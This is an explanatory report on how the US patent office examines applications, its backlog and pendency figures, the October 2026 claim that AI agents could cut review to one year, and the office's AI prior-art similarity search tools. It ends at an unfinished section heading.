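# The US patent office's plan to give examiners AI agents

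## How a US patent application is examined, and why it takes so long

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the date of the application. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), an agency of the Department of Commerce, decides whether to grant US patents. Its patent examiners, who are trained in engineering, science or another technical field, judge whether each application meets the legal conditions. The office employed 8,944 examiners at the end of September 2024.

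Applicants currently wait more than a year and a half, on average, for an examiner's first decision. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the office's Acting Commissioner for Patents, said in October 2026 that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the whole review to one year. How much time the agents could save depends on how the time is spent now.

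### From filing to outcome

An application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and explains how to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the patent would protect. For a fishing lure that lights up in water, the first claim might cover "a fishing lure with a hollow body, a lamp inside the body, and a switch that closes when water touches it". The specification may describe ten versions of the lure, but the examiner focuses mainly on the wording of the claims.

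The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Intellectual Property* (2025) how an application reaches an examiner. Staff first check that the application is complete, and contractors then classify it by technology. The class determines which of nine technology centers receives the application, and which art unit within that center. An art unit is a group of examiners who work on related inventions. Its manager, called a supervisory patent examiner, assigns the application to one of them. USPTO officials told GAO that supervisors assign applications by workload and do not match an application's difficulty to an examiner's skills.

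An application spends most of the time before its first decision waiting in a queue behind older ones. Until recently, applicants had little idea how long they would wait. Since May 2026, the office has sent a notice three months before it assigns an application to an examiner, and it has brought back an online estimate of the months remaining, according to *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Miller Johnson.

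When the application's turn comes, the examiner reads the claims, works out what each one covers, and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, publications and products. For the lure, this means searching illuminated fishing tackle and probably other fields where someone might have used a water-activated switch, such as lamps on life jackets. The examiner then writes an office action, a decision that rejects or allows the claims and gives reasons. The first office action on the merits is called the first action. Primary examiners, who have passed a program to earn signing authority, sign their own office actions, but a primary examiner must review and approve a junior examiner's before it goes out.

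After a rejection, the applicant may reply by arguing that the examiner misread an earlier patent or by amending the claims, for example by narrowing "a lamp" to "a lamp that flashes faster as the lure sinks". An amendment like that can require the examiner to search again, because the first search did not cover flashing lamps. The applicant and examiner can also hold an interview, usually by phone or video, at several points in the process. One USPTO pilot program listed by GAO let applicants discuss the prior art with the examiner before the first action. Another, now closed, gave examiners extra time after a final rejection, part of which they could use for an interview.

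The examiner considers the reply and issues a final action. Despite the name, an applicant who receives a final rejection still has choices. The applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office, or pay for a request for continued examination (RCE), which reopens the case before the examiner, sometimes more than once. If the applicant gives up, the office records the application as abandoned.

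If the examiner allows the claims, clerical staff mail a notice of allowance, the applicant pays a fee, and the office issues the patent. In a 2026 bulletin, the USPTO reported that these notices were going out late because volumes had risen and the staff who support the mailing also process about two million incoming documents a year. In March 2026, the law professor Dennis Crouch put the allowance rate, roughly the share of finished applications that end in a patent, at 75%. Crouch (2026) noted in *The Real-Time View* that an application from 2020 takes two to four years to resolve.

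### The four legal tests

An examiner applies the four tests from Title 35 of the US Code, the federal patent statute, to the claims. Practitioners refer to the tests by section number.

Section 101 concerns eligibility, which is whether a patent can cover that kind of invention at all. Processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter qualify if they are new and useful. Laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas do not. The lure is clearly eligible, but a claim to the discovery that certain fish swim toward light would not be, however valuable the discovery was to anglers. Examiners find eligibility much harder to judge for software and medical diagnostics than for fishing tackle.

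A claim fails the novelty requirement of section 102 if a single piece of prior art shows everything in it. An old catalog page showing a hollow lure with a lamp and a water-activated switch would defeat the inventor's claim, even if the catalog company never sold one.

Section 103 requires that the invention be non-obvious, which takes more judgment to assess. Suppose no single document shows the whole lure, but one patent shows a lure with a lamp and an ordinary switch, and another shows a life-jacket lamp that turns on in water. The examiner must decide whether a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious to combine the two. In much of the argument between examiners and applicants' lawyers, the examiner combines documents and the lawyer explains why nobody would have combined them.

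The last test, section 112, concerns the application itself. The description must be full and clear enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, and the claims must make clear what the patent covers. If the inventor claimed a lamp "of pleasing brightness", competitors could not know which lamps to avoid making.

To apply Sections 102 and 103, examiners have to search for prior art, which is the most time-consuming part of the job. Unless an examiner finds prior art that rules out the claim, the search has no clear end, because failing to find any doesn't prove that none exists. The examiner has to decide when to stop. The amount of material to search also keeps growing. The office had issued more than 12 million patents by 2024, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015.

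### Counts and hours

The office largely determines how long an examiner can search, because it allots hours to each application based on the technology and the examiner's seniority. The average is about 20 hours for the whole examination. GAO found that the search can take about half of that, though elsewhere in the same audit it put searching at approximately 40% of examiners' time. One examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 hours for an application on satellite communication. A junior examiner might get 30.2 hours for the same lure, more than double what an examiner at the top of the scale would get.

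The office measures examiners' output in counts. A first action earns 1.25 counts, and later steps, such as the action that answers the applicant's reply, earn up to 0.5. Each examiner has a production requirement, an amount of work to complete in a given period. The office calculates it from the examiner's seniority, the complexity of the technology and the hours actually spent on examination, so vacation and training lower it. According to the USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025), examination took up 72.9% of examiners' time in fiscal 2024, leave took up 18.6%, and training, meetings and other duties took up the rest. An average 40-hour week therefore includes about 29 hours of examination, enough for roughly one and a half applications from start to finish. In practice, examiners divide the week between first actions on some cases and replies on others.

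Examiners earn the most counts for the first action, so they have a reason to put their effort there and move quickly through what follows, however much new material the applicant sends in. The office intends some of this, since it wants first actions to be complete. But an amendment can amount to a new application, and the examiner gets only a fraction of the credit for examining it. One examiner told GAO that applicants rewrite the entire set of claims after the first action, and that the four hours allowed for a final rejection are not enough to examine the new set properly.

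Twenty hours of work is a small part of a wait of more than 20 months. Much of the wait is time in the queue, which applicants can pay to skip. Under the Track One program, which cost a large company $4,000 in 2022, the office promised a final outcome within 12 months. The law firm Fox Rothschild reported from the office's data that in 2022 these cases took an average of 1.8 months to reach a first action and 4.5 months to reach a final outcome, counted from the day the office accepted the request. They had to meet the same legal tests as other applications. Applicants who pay for speed probably also reply faster, which would account for some of the difference. The program cannot work for everybody, because each case that moves ahead pushes the others back. Still, Track One shows that an examination can be finished in well under a year once an examiner picks it up.

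### Two measures of waiting

The office reports the wait, or pendency, in two ways. First-action pendency runs from the filing date to the first action. Total pendency runs from the filing date to the final outcome, either a patent or abandonment, so it includes the time the applicant takes to reply. The USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* defines both as averages over the cases that reached the relevant milestone in the past three months. The traditional version of total pendency leaves out every application with an RCE, which removes many of the slowest cases. The office publishes a separate figure that includes them.

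The latest official figure for first-action pendency is 20.8 months, an average for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, through July. *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (Kappos, 2026), a statement to Congress by the patent office's director from 2009 to 2013, cites this figure from the office's dashboard. The latest official figure for total pendency is 27.9 months, for February 2026. The current director gave it to a House subcommittee in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026), which put first-action pendency that month at 22.2 months. Both had risen since January 2025, when total pendency was 26.2 months and first-action pendency was 20.5 months.

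It is hard to tell whether the wait is now getting shorter. The average wait for a first action was 22.6 months in fiscal 2025, so 20.8 looks like an improvement, and Kappos described it as one. But in a footnote to the same testimony, he wrote that pendency had "not yet followed" the falling number of unexamined applications. The wait for a final decision has clearly grown. In November 2026, GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a second, more recent audit, found that it was 11% longer in August 2026 than in January 2025. If the auditors started from the same 26.2 months, the wait in August was about 29 months, above the office's ceiling of 28.1 for the end of September.

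Part of the increase is a side effect of clearing old cases. Squires told the subcommittee that the office had assigned examiners to the 80,000 oldest applications in the queue and had acted on roughly 70% of them. An application counts toward first-action pendency only when an examiner first acts on it. If examiners issue 100 first actions, all on cases that have waited 20 months, the average is 20 months. If 20 of those actions instead go to cases that have waited 36 months, the average rises to 23.2 months, even though examiners have done the same amount of work and the queue hasn't grown. Squires expected the effect to level off and then reverse.

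When the patent office misses certain deadlines, the law can also extend the patent's term, which keeps competitors out for longer. The USPTO (2026) reported that 74% of the actions it mailed in fiscal 2025 met those deadlines, against a target of 80%.

The office was faster in the recent past. First-action pendency, the average wait for the office's first substantive response, fell from 28.0 months in fiscal 2011 to 14.7 in fiscal 2019. Total pendency fell from 33.7 months in fiscal 2011 to 23.3 in fiscal 2020. The Department of Commerce announced in *USPTO Meets Critical Goals to Reduce Patent Examination Pendency* that 14.7 months was the shortest wait for a first action since January 2002. Kappos credited the power that Congress gave the office in 2011 to set its own fees, which paid for more examiners and better computer systems.

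### The backlog

The long waits result from a backlog of applications that have not yet had a first action. The backlog peaked in January 2025. In April 2026 the USPTO (2026) announced that first actions had outnumbered new applications so far that fiscal year, for the first time in nearly a decade.

| Date | Unexamined applications | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2011 | 669,625 | Kappos |
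| Fiscal 2018 | 522,149 | Kappos |
| January 2025 | 837,928 | USPTO |
| End of fiscal 2025 | 788,229 | Squires |
| 6 April 2026 | 776,995 | USPTO |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 | GAO |
| Target, no date set | under 599,000 | GAO |

The office received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before, so the August 2026 backlog equals about 19 months of new filings. That is close to the current wait for a first action, as expected when examiners finish cases about as fast as new ones arrive. To shorten the queue, they have to finish more cases than arrive, and keep doing so for years. The backlog fell by about 82,000 from January 2025 to August 2026. Squires had called reaching about 688,000 by the end of September 2026 "ambitious, but attainable", but in August the backlog was still about 68,000 above that target. The larger goal, a backlog of under 599,000, would return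 it to its 2020 level. How soon the office gets there depends heavily on how many examiners leave.

The backlog also omits a good deal of work, including design applications and RCEs. It counts new applications for utility patents (the ordinary kind, on how something works), along with plant patents and reissues of existing patents. Leaving out RCEs matters more as the office speeds up, because first actions lead to replies some months later, and then to final rejections, some of which lead to RCEs. In September 2026, Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* said RCEs had ballooned, partly because of the office's success with new applications. Some of the work that left the backlog has therefore returned to the same examiners as RCEs.

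### What makes a tool an agent

An AI tool shortens the queue only if it saves examiners time and they spend that time on other applications. The time it can save depends on how much of the job it takes over, which varies with the kind of tool.

A search tool does one step of the examination. The examiner gives it an application or a description, and it returns a ranked list of similar documents. For the lure, the list might include the life-jacket lamp. The examiner still has to open the documents, judge whether they count against the claim, and write the office action. Examiners have had AI search tools like this since 2021.

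Chatbots run on generative AI, which produces text or images. Here the term mostly means large language models. An examiner could give a chatbot the lure claim and an old patent and ask whether the patent shows a switch that closes in water. The chatbot would answer, perhaps with the relevant passage, then wait for the next question. It can help with many parts of the job, but the examiner decides what to ask and in what order.

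An examiner can give an AI agent a task of several steps, which the agent carries out using tools such as search, with limited step-by-step direction. If asked to check the lure claim for novelty, the agent might split the claim into body, lamp and switch, write its own search queries and read the results. If none of them showed the switch, it could search again among marine safety equipment, then return a table that matches each part of the claim to a passage in the prior art. The types differ by degree, and a chatbot that can run searches on its own is already partway to being an agent.

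Giving the agent more steps saves more time, but it also makes errors harder to see. If the agent took "lamp" to mean an electric bulb, it might never look for lures with chemical light sticks, and its table would still look complete. An examiner who had chosen the queries would be more likely to notice the gap. Checking the agent's work properly also takes time, which reduces the time saved.

The office uses the word more loosely. In his opening statement to the subcommittee in March 2026, Squires called a new trademark classification tool "agentic-AI" and described the patent tool as a search assistant that delivers a top-ten list of prior art. By the definition above, the patent tool is a search tool. Squires said the trademark tool gives an answer in five seconds, compared with five months of manual searching, but this does not show how many steps the tool takes or who chooses them. In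 his written testimony, he also listed AI virtual assistants and tools for creating and reviewing office actions among the projects in development. These would do more of the examiner's own work than a tool that lists documents.

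## What the office announced in October 2026, and whether one year is possible

### The statement

The one-year figure became public on 21 October 2026, when Nextgov/FCW and Government Executive, two news sites that cover the federal government, ran the same article. In it, Graham quoted Schindler as saying that AI agents "can shorten that [review process] to one year". The reason Schindler gave was that people can talk things over by phone.

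The words in square brackets are an editorial addition explaining what Schindler meant by "that". They don't make clear whether he meant the whole wait from filing or only the exchange between examiner and applicant. He also gives no start date, budget or particular task for the agents in the quoted sentence.

The office had been more specific about the tasks six months earlier in its budget request, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026). It told Congress that it would deploy "new tools like Agentic AI" to help examiners "as they see fit", and listed uses including searching for prior art, summarizing applications, creating and reviewing office actions, and checking claims against sections 101 and 112. Some of the listed items, such as an image search for design patents, are search tools rather than agents. If examiners use the tools only as they see fit, the time saved will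 also depend on how many choose to use them.

The request does not suggest a large new purchase. The budget line that pays for these tools is $163.1 million in fiscal 2027, $2.8 million less than the office would need to continue as before. That line also covers other patent software and the move to cloud computing, so the agents' share is unclear. In April, Schindler said the office would not expand its pilots without clear evidence of better quality, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout*.

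### Who would carry out the plan

Schindler spent most of his career representing patent applicants. The USPTO's *Barry J. Schindler*, his official biography, describes a patent lawyer with more than 30 years' experience and a degree in chemical engineering, who obtained hundreds of US patents for clients. He co-chaired the patent group at the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which had more than 150 registered attorneys and agents. He joined the office around April 2026 as a Deputy Commissioner for Patents responsible for AI. On 31 July, World IP Review's *USPTO appoints new acting commissioner for patents* (2026) reported his promotion. He now runs an organization of almost 11,000 people, about 9,500 of them examiners.

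His post is temporary, as are several around it. Valencia Martin Wallace, who led the patent side in March, was also an acting commissioner (IPO, *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts*, 2026). The office's second-in-command, Coke Morgan Stewart, announced in July that she was leaving early, and McDermott reported in *Anne Mendez Named Acting USPTO Deputy Director Following Stewart’s Departure* (2026) that the chief administrative officer would stand in. In November, Quinn criticized the office for "significant leadership vacancies, temporary appointments, and weakened oversight" in *USPTO Leadership Vacancies Raise Questions About Squires' Management and Priorities* (2026).

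The vacancies matter because a backlog of this size takes years to clear, and whoever gets the permanent job may have other priorities. But the plan does not depend on Schindler alone. The budget request that included the agentic tools went to Congress the month he arrived, and Squires, the director, has promoted AI tools throughout 2026. A commissioner also signs a yearly agreement with the Secretary of Commerce that sets measurable goals. If such an agreement included the one-year figure and a date, it would be much easier to hold the office to it.

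### Two readings of "one year"

On one reading, an application would go from filing to final outcome in 12 months. That wait, known as total pendency, was 27.9 months in February 2026, so the office would have to cut it by more than half.

On the other reading, the year starts with the first action and covers only the exchange that follows. For February 2026, subtracting first-action pendency (22.2 months) from total pendency (27.9 months) gives a rough estimate of 5.7 months for that exchange. The two averages cover different applications, and the total excludes every case with an RCE, so the true figure for all applications is higher. Still, the average application without an RCE seems to finish well within a year of its first action. Agents could speed up the slower cases, but for most applicants "one year" would not be an improvement.

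Schindler's reason fits this second reading better. Examiners and applicants nearly always talk after the first action, once both have seen the prior art. Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026), an account of an office webinar on interviews, describes interviews before the first action as rare. A phone call can therefore do little to shorten the wait for a first action, which takes up most of the 27.9 months.

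### How far the backlog would have to fall

The wait in a queue, in years, is roughly the number of cases waiting divided by the number that leave each year. If a clinic has 300 patients waiting and sees 200 a year, a new patient waits about a year and a half. The author's own estimates below apply the same rule to the patent office.

The backlog in August 2026 was 756,000 applications, and 475,000 new ones arrive each year. If examiners issue first actions at the same rate as applications arrive, a new application would wait about 19 months for its first action.

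This works only if the yearly figure, like the backlog, leaves out RCEs. In its budget request, the USPTO forecasts 630,000 utility, plant and reissue filings in fiscal 2027. Of these, 494,000 are original applications, and most of the rest are RCEs. The 475,233 applications of fiscal 2025 would also reach 494,000 in fiscal 2027 if they grew by 2% a year, the rate in the office's forecast, so they are almost certainly original applications only.

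This estimate uses new filings as a stand-in for first actions. Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) reports 545,000 first actions in fiscal 2024, which would shorten the estimated wait to about 17 months. That figure probably includes first actions on RCEs, because fewer than 475,000 new applications arrived that year and the backlog was still growing. If examiners had taken first actions on 545,000 new applications, the backlog would have shrunk.

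The backlog gives a better estimate of the wait. It fell by about 32,000 in the 11 months to August 2026. If about 485,000 new applications were arriving a year, examiners must have been clearing around 520,000 a year. At that rate, the wait is between 17 and 18 months. The official average of 20.8 months is longer because it covers applications filed when the queue was longer, and because examiners have been working through the oldest cases.

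For the whole process to take a year, the first action has to come early enough to leave time for the exchange between the applicant and the examiner that follows. The table shows the backlog that would allow this if 475,000 applications arrived each year and the backlog stayed the same size.

| Time from first action to outcome | Longest possible wait for first action | Backlog needed | Cut from 756,000 |
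|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (implied by the office's forecasts) | 5 months | 198,000 | 74% |
| 5.7 months (February 2026) | 6.3 months | 249,000 | 67% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 356,000 | 53% |
| None | 12 months | 475,000 | 37% |

The last row describes an office that settles every application on the day of its first action, which is impossible. Even that office would need a much smaller backlog than the USPTO's target of under 599,000, which corresponds to a wait of about 15 months for a first action. From January 2025 to August 2026, the backlog fell by about 52,000 a year. At that rate, reaching 249,000 would take nearly ten years.

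If the year starts at the first action, the backlog does not have to fall. An applicant could wait 19 months for a first action and another 12 for the patent, or more than two and a half years in total.

The office's forecast also rules out the first reading for some time. In April the USPTO gave Congress two sets of figures, one assuming it would get the extra money it was asking for and one assuming it would not.

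| Fiscal year | First action, with increase | Final outcome, with increase | First action, without | Final outcome, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18.1 months | 25.5 months | 18.9 months | 25.7 months |
| 2028 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 18.3 | 24.4 |
| 2029 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| 2030 | 13.7 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 25.7 |
| 2031 | 12.7 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 27.5 |

Even with the increase, the office expected the whole process to take more than 19 months in fiscal 2031. The closest figure to "one year" is the 12.7 months it expected a first action to take that year. The increase pays mainly for people, adding 542 positions in fiscal 2027 and 899 by fiscal 2031, when the new examiners would cost about $209 million a year. The forecast does not separate the effect of AI from that of the new examiners, though the office was already planning to use agentic tools when it made the forecast.

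In the same document, the office set a goal of "virtually eliminating" the backlog, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast of a 12.7-month wait in fiscal 2031. If filings keep growing by 2% a year, that wait implies that about 566,000 applications will still be in the queue. The forecast is also uncertain. According to Brachmann's (2026) summary in *GAO Report*, the auditors consider the backlog goals unsustainable if examiners keep leaving.

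AI agents improved quickly during 2026, so Schindler may have had better tools in mind than the office did in April. If so, the office could publish a new forecast of how many extra applications it expects examiners to finish.

### From saved hours to finished applications

If an agent saved an examiner four of the 20 hours that an average application takes, the examiner could finish five applications in the time that four take now, an increase of 25%. If every examiner did this, the office would clear about 650,000 new applications a year instead of 520,000. If filings stayed flat at 475,000 a year, the backlog would fall to 249,000 in about three years. If filings grew by 2% a year, it would take closer to three and a half.

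That is much faster than the present pace, which shows why the office is interested in agents. But it depends on examiners spending all the saved time on more applications. An examiner might instead use the four hours to search more thoroughly, which would probably improve the patents but wouldn't shorten the queue.

The office has two main ways to turn saved hours into output. It can allot fewer hours to each application, which raises the production requirement, or it can pay examiners who exceed the requirement. It already spends heavily on such pay, and its fiscal 2027 request includes about $239 million for overtime and production incentives. Cutting the hours is cheaper, but it is risky if the office doesn't yet know how much time the tools save. If an examiner's allotment falls by four hours and the agent saves only two, the examiner has to cut two hours of other work, most likely by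 spending less time on the search.

First actions also take up supervisors' time. Since October 2025, supervisory patent examiners have had to review every first action by a senior examiner before it goes out, according to the USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), a set of slides on the performance rules for that fiscal year. The review is short and covers only the independent claims (those that stand on their own) and any others the examiner wants to allow. Still, 25% more first actions would mean 25% more of these reviews. Unless supervisors get extra time or tools of their own, part of the backlog could shift to them.

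### What a phone call can save

Interviews can save time because written exchanges are slow. An applicant normally has three months to answer an office action and can pay to extend that to six, and the examiner then needs time to reply. As a result, a misunderstanding that a five-minute conversation would resolve can take most of a year to resolve in writing.

Suppose the examiner rejects the fishing lure because an old patent shows a lamp that turns on when water pressure closes a switch. The inventor's lawyer replies that a pressure switch is a different thing. In a final rejection, the examiner answers that the claim covers any "switch that closes when water touches it", and that water touches a pressure switch too. The lawyer now sees the problem, pays for an RCE, and changes the claim to a switch with two bare contacts that water connects. If the lawyer had interviewed the examiner after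 the first action, the lawyer would have learned how the examiner read the claim and could have proposed the new wording then, and one written amendment might have been enough.

The USPTO's *Interview Best Practices* (2026), guidance from May, also says that small amendments suggested on a call can often settle a difference over what a claim means. It explains that a call cannot replace the paperwork because the office acts only on the written record. Someone has to write down what was said, and the applicant still has to file the amendment. The examiner then runs a final search, which can turn up new prior art and undo any agreement reached on the call.

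Fewer rounds would also indirectly shorten the queue, because examiners who write fewer final rejections and handle fewer RCEs have more time for new applications. The office expects roughly 136,000 filings other than original applications in fiscal 2027, most of them RCEs, so examiners could avoid a good deal of work.

Agents would most likely lead to more phone calls by helping examiners prepare, though Schindler doesn't explain the link in the quoted sentence. An examiner may not have looked at a case for weeks or months before an interview. An agent could set out the claims, the rejections and the relevant passages of the prior art, and run a quick search on the applicant's proposed wording before the call. For the lure, the examiner could then say during the interview whether anyone had already used bare contacts. Without that search, the examiner often has to say that the new wording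 needs more study, and the case returns to written correspondence.

### The limit on credited interview time

A year before Schindler's statement, the office had limited the time it credited examiners for interviews. Before 1 October 2025, an examiner received one hour for each interview. Under the performance plan for fiscal 2026, which applied from that date, an examiner received one hour for each new application or RCE in which he or she held an interview. Examiners needed a supervisor's approval to receive time for additional interviews. The hour also had to cover preparation and any related tasks.

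The rule limited only the credit, so examiners could still hold a second interview. But an examiner who held one without approval lost time that would otherwise have gone toward the production requirement. The same plan had raised the output needed for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100% of the assigned amount.

The office changed the rule because it thought examiners were getting the hour too easily. According to Snell & Wilmer, a computer system had granted it since fiscal 2021 whenever an interview summary entered the record. The office concluded that examiners were getting a full hour for calls to arrange a meeting or correct grammar. In its slides, the USPTO said the new rule "promotes interviews as a tool to advance prosecution" (the exchange between applicant and office).

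Many applicants' lawyers saw it as a restriction. OBWB's *Update on Examiner Interview Procedures at the USPTO* reproduces a notice in which examiners began telling them that interview time was "limited to 1 interview per new application/RCE". Fox Rothschild's *USPTO Implements Change to Restrict Examiner Interviews* warned that more examiners might refuse interviews after a final rejection. Those are often the interviews that can make an RCE unnecessary. The lawyers advised using the one credited interview early, after the first action.

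In the July 2026 webinar, where Schindler took questions, the speakers called the idea that the office disfavored interviews "absolutely incorrect". They said that an applicant who wants a second interview need only show that it will move the case forward, for example by discussing an amendment that answers the prior art. The applicant does not have to show that the examiner will then allow the claims. Snell & Wilmer add that examiners and supervisors had been relying on an internal email from October 2025 that seemed to permit only one interview per round. Many of them may therefore have spent nine months thinking the rule was stricter than it was.

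The clarification removes a misunderstanding, but to hold a second interview an examiner must still either ask a supervisor or work an hour unpaid. Crediting more interviews would not take much examiner time. In fiscal 2025 examiners held about six interviews for every ten applications that they allowed or that applicants abandoned or refiled. Crediting one more hour on every application would add 5% to the average of 20 hours. An examiner told GAO that examiners get four hours for a final rejection, so an extra interview would save time overall if it avoided a final rejection in more than one case in four. The office could test this by crediting second interviews in a few art units and counting the final rejections and RCEs that follow.

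## AI search for prior art: Similarity Search and the 2025–2026 automated search pilot

An agent needs a search tool to check an applicant's new wording before a phone call. Searching takes eight to ten of the 20 hours an average application gets, so AI could save more time here than at any other step. The office also has more experience using AI for searching than for the rest of the examiner's work. GAO lists the wider use of AI search tools among the office's efforts to cut the backlog.

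### Keyword search and similarity search

In a keyword search, the examiner combines words with operators such as AND and OR. For the fishing lure, a first query might be "(lure OR bait) AND (lamp OR light) AND switch AND water". The system returns every document that matches the query and no others, so the examiner knows exactly what the search covered.

This method can miss relevant patents because inventors describe the same thing in different words. An old patent might claim "an angling device with a luminous element energized upon immersion", which is very close to the lure but contains none of the words in the query. Experienced examiners add synonyms, but they can't think of all of them.

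A similarity search compares the meaning of whole texts. The office has said only that its tool uses "trained AI models", but such tools usually represent a text's meaning as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A model first converts every patent in the collection into a vector. When an examiner starts a search, the model does the same for the application, and the system ranks the patents by how closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the application's vector.

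The model learns to recognize similar texts from examples. According to the USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022), the office trained its models on the text of patents, their classifications, the citations between documents, and people's ratings of how similar documents are. It left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias.

Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, most with no simple meaning. The invented example below uses three, which measure how much a document is about fishing, lighting and water-activated switches. The lure application scores 3, 2 and 2.

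| Document | Fishing, lighting, water switch | Similarity to application | With the switch emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighted lure with an ordinary switch | 3, 3, 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Plain wooden lure | 4, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Life-jacket lamp that turns on in water | 0, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Here it runs from 0, for documents with nothing in common, to 1, for documents with the same mix of subjects. For the life-jacket lamp, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3×0 + 2×2 + 2×3 = 10. Dividing 10 by the vectors' lengths, 4.12 and 3.61, gives 0.67.

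The life-jacket lamp comes last in the first ranking, behind a wooden lure with no lamp, because the application is mostly about fishing. But an examiner who wants to reject the claim as obvious needs to find the life-jacket lamp and combine it with the lighted lure. If the examiner emphasizes the switch, the life-jacket lamp moves to the top. The last column represents this emphasis by doubling the application's third number, which is only an illustration because the office has not published how its tool weights emphasized text.

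In the office's tool, examiners can emphasize paragraphs, sentences, single words, or codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which groups patents by subject. For the lure, an examiner could emphasize the code for water-activated switches to shift the search away from fishing tackle.

Similarity search can also miss relevant patents. A 200-page patent on survival equipment might mention a water-activated switch in one sentence, which would barely affect a vector for the whole document. A keyword search would find that sentence if the examiner guessed the right words. Some similarity search systems reduce this problem by storing a separate vector for each passage. A ranked list also has no natural end, because every patent in the collection is similar to the application to some degree. An examiner who stops reading after 50 results can't tell from the list alone whether the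 51st was relevant.

Examiners therefore need both methods. The USPTO describes its similarity tool as a way to "augment—not replace" other searches and lets examiners decide whether to apply the results.

### The office's tools and what they cover

The office released its first AI search feature, More Like This Document, in October 2021. The examiner picks a patent, called the anchor, and the feature lists others like it. It is not much use until the examiner has found a good anchor. The office trained the feature partly on citations made by examiners around the world (USPTO, 2021).

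Similarity Search followed in September 2022. It starts from the text of the application, so an examiner can run it before finding any prior art. It replaced an older program that counted how often words appeared in an application and looked for patents with a similar pattern. The older program could take hours, while Similarity Search takes seconds. Examiners can also easily repeat a search when the applicant amends the claims.

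The tool searches only patents and published patent applications, from the United States and abroad. It can't find the old catalog page that would defeat the lure's novelty, nor can it find journal articles, websites or products. Coverage of patents is also uneven. According to *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo to examiners from an assistant commissioner, the wider search system has the full text of US patents back to 1920, though the text before 1970 comes from scans. For many foreign patents since 1978, it has an English abstract. If the abstract is the only English text available, a detail deep in a foreign patent may be hard to find by any text search.

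Similarity Search also ignores drawings. The law firm OBWB points out in *AI Use at the USPTO* that a drawing can show a machine that is hard to describe in words. The firm advises applicants' lawyers to describe their drawings in detail, because the tool works only from the text.

At first, examiners could choose whether to use the AI tools. In July 2025, the office made them mandatory for every patent application, according to *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026). Hanlon's memo of October 2025 added the rule to the examination manual and applied it specifically to Similarity Search in utility and plant applications. Examiners must put the query and the documents it retrieved on record, not just a note that they used the tool.

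A mandatory search adds work if the examiner also does all the usual keyword searches. It saves time only if it turns up a good document early or gives the examiner enough confidence to stop sooner. In February 2026 the office added three enhanced tools for Similarity Search, but Squires did not describe them in the testimony or estimate the hours they save.

### How much examiners use the tools, and what they think of them

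The office often points to how much examiners use AI search. In Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications*, Greg Vidovich, then an acting deputy commissioner for patents, said that examiners had used Patents End-to-End Search, the office's main search system, almost 850,000 times from March 2024 through February 2025. That system includes keyword search as well as the AI features.

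He probably meant only the AI features. The office has about 8,900 examiners, so 850,000 uses a year is about 95 per examiner, or fewer than two a week. That is far too low for a system that examiners use for several hours on every application. It would be plausible for the AI features, at roughly 1.6 uses for each first action the office issued in fiscal 2024. Vidovich expected close to a million uses in fiscal 2025.

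These figures cover a period when use was mostly voluntary, so they are some evidence that examiners found the features worth trying. Later figures will be less informative because examiners now have to run the search. Usage counts also don't measure how often the results led examiners to documents they would otherwise have missed.

The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported in *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) that the USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on its patent search AI tool by July 2024. The USPTO tracked how many examiners used the tool but not whether their searches improved. A USPTO official told the auditors that the agency had broadly defined success as releasing the tool.

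The auditors also surveyed examiners in August 2024. Among those who had used the features, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. Commerce OIG warned against applying the results to all examiners because only 1,822 of 8,805 answered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also more than two years old and predates the February 2026 tools. Still, it is much broader evidence than a few online comments, and it suggests that many users were disappointed.

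The USPTO agreed with the auditors' recommendations. It replied that it had built the search tools with measures of how examiners used them to decide patentability, and that examiners served on the development teams. It also promised to keep surveying users. The auditors had found that the office failed to seek examiners' views before it began developing the tool. Officials told them that the director at the time had ordered the tool and that the office was expected to put it into use quickly.

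Squires told Congress about one result beyond usage, saying that AI had helped examiners put foreign prior art on record more often. This could be an improvement, since relevant foreign patents are easy to miss in an English keyword search. But he gave no figures, and an examiner can put a document on record without relying on it to reject a claim.

More documents can also lead to weaker rejections. OBWB describes an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that combine five or more documents, and suggests that examiners may be picking pieces from the ranked list. The firm calls this anecdotal. In the lure example, a rejection that combines a lighted lure with a life-jacket lamp is easy to follow, but one that takes the body, lamp, battery, seal and switch from five patents gives the applicant's lawyer much more to dispute, and a longer argument takes up examiner time.

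### Searching by image

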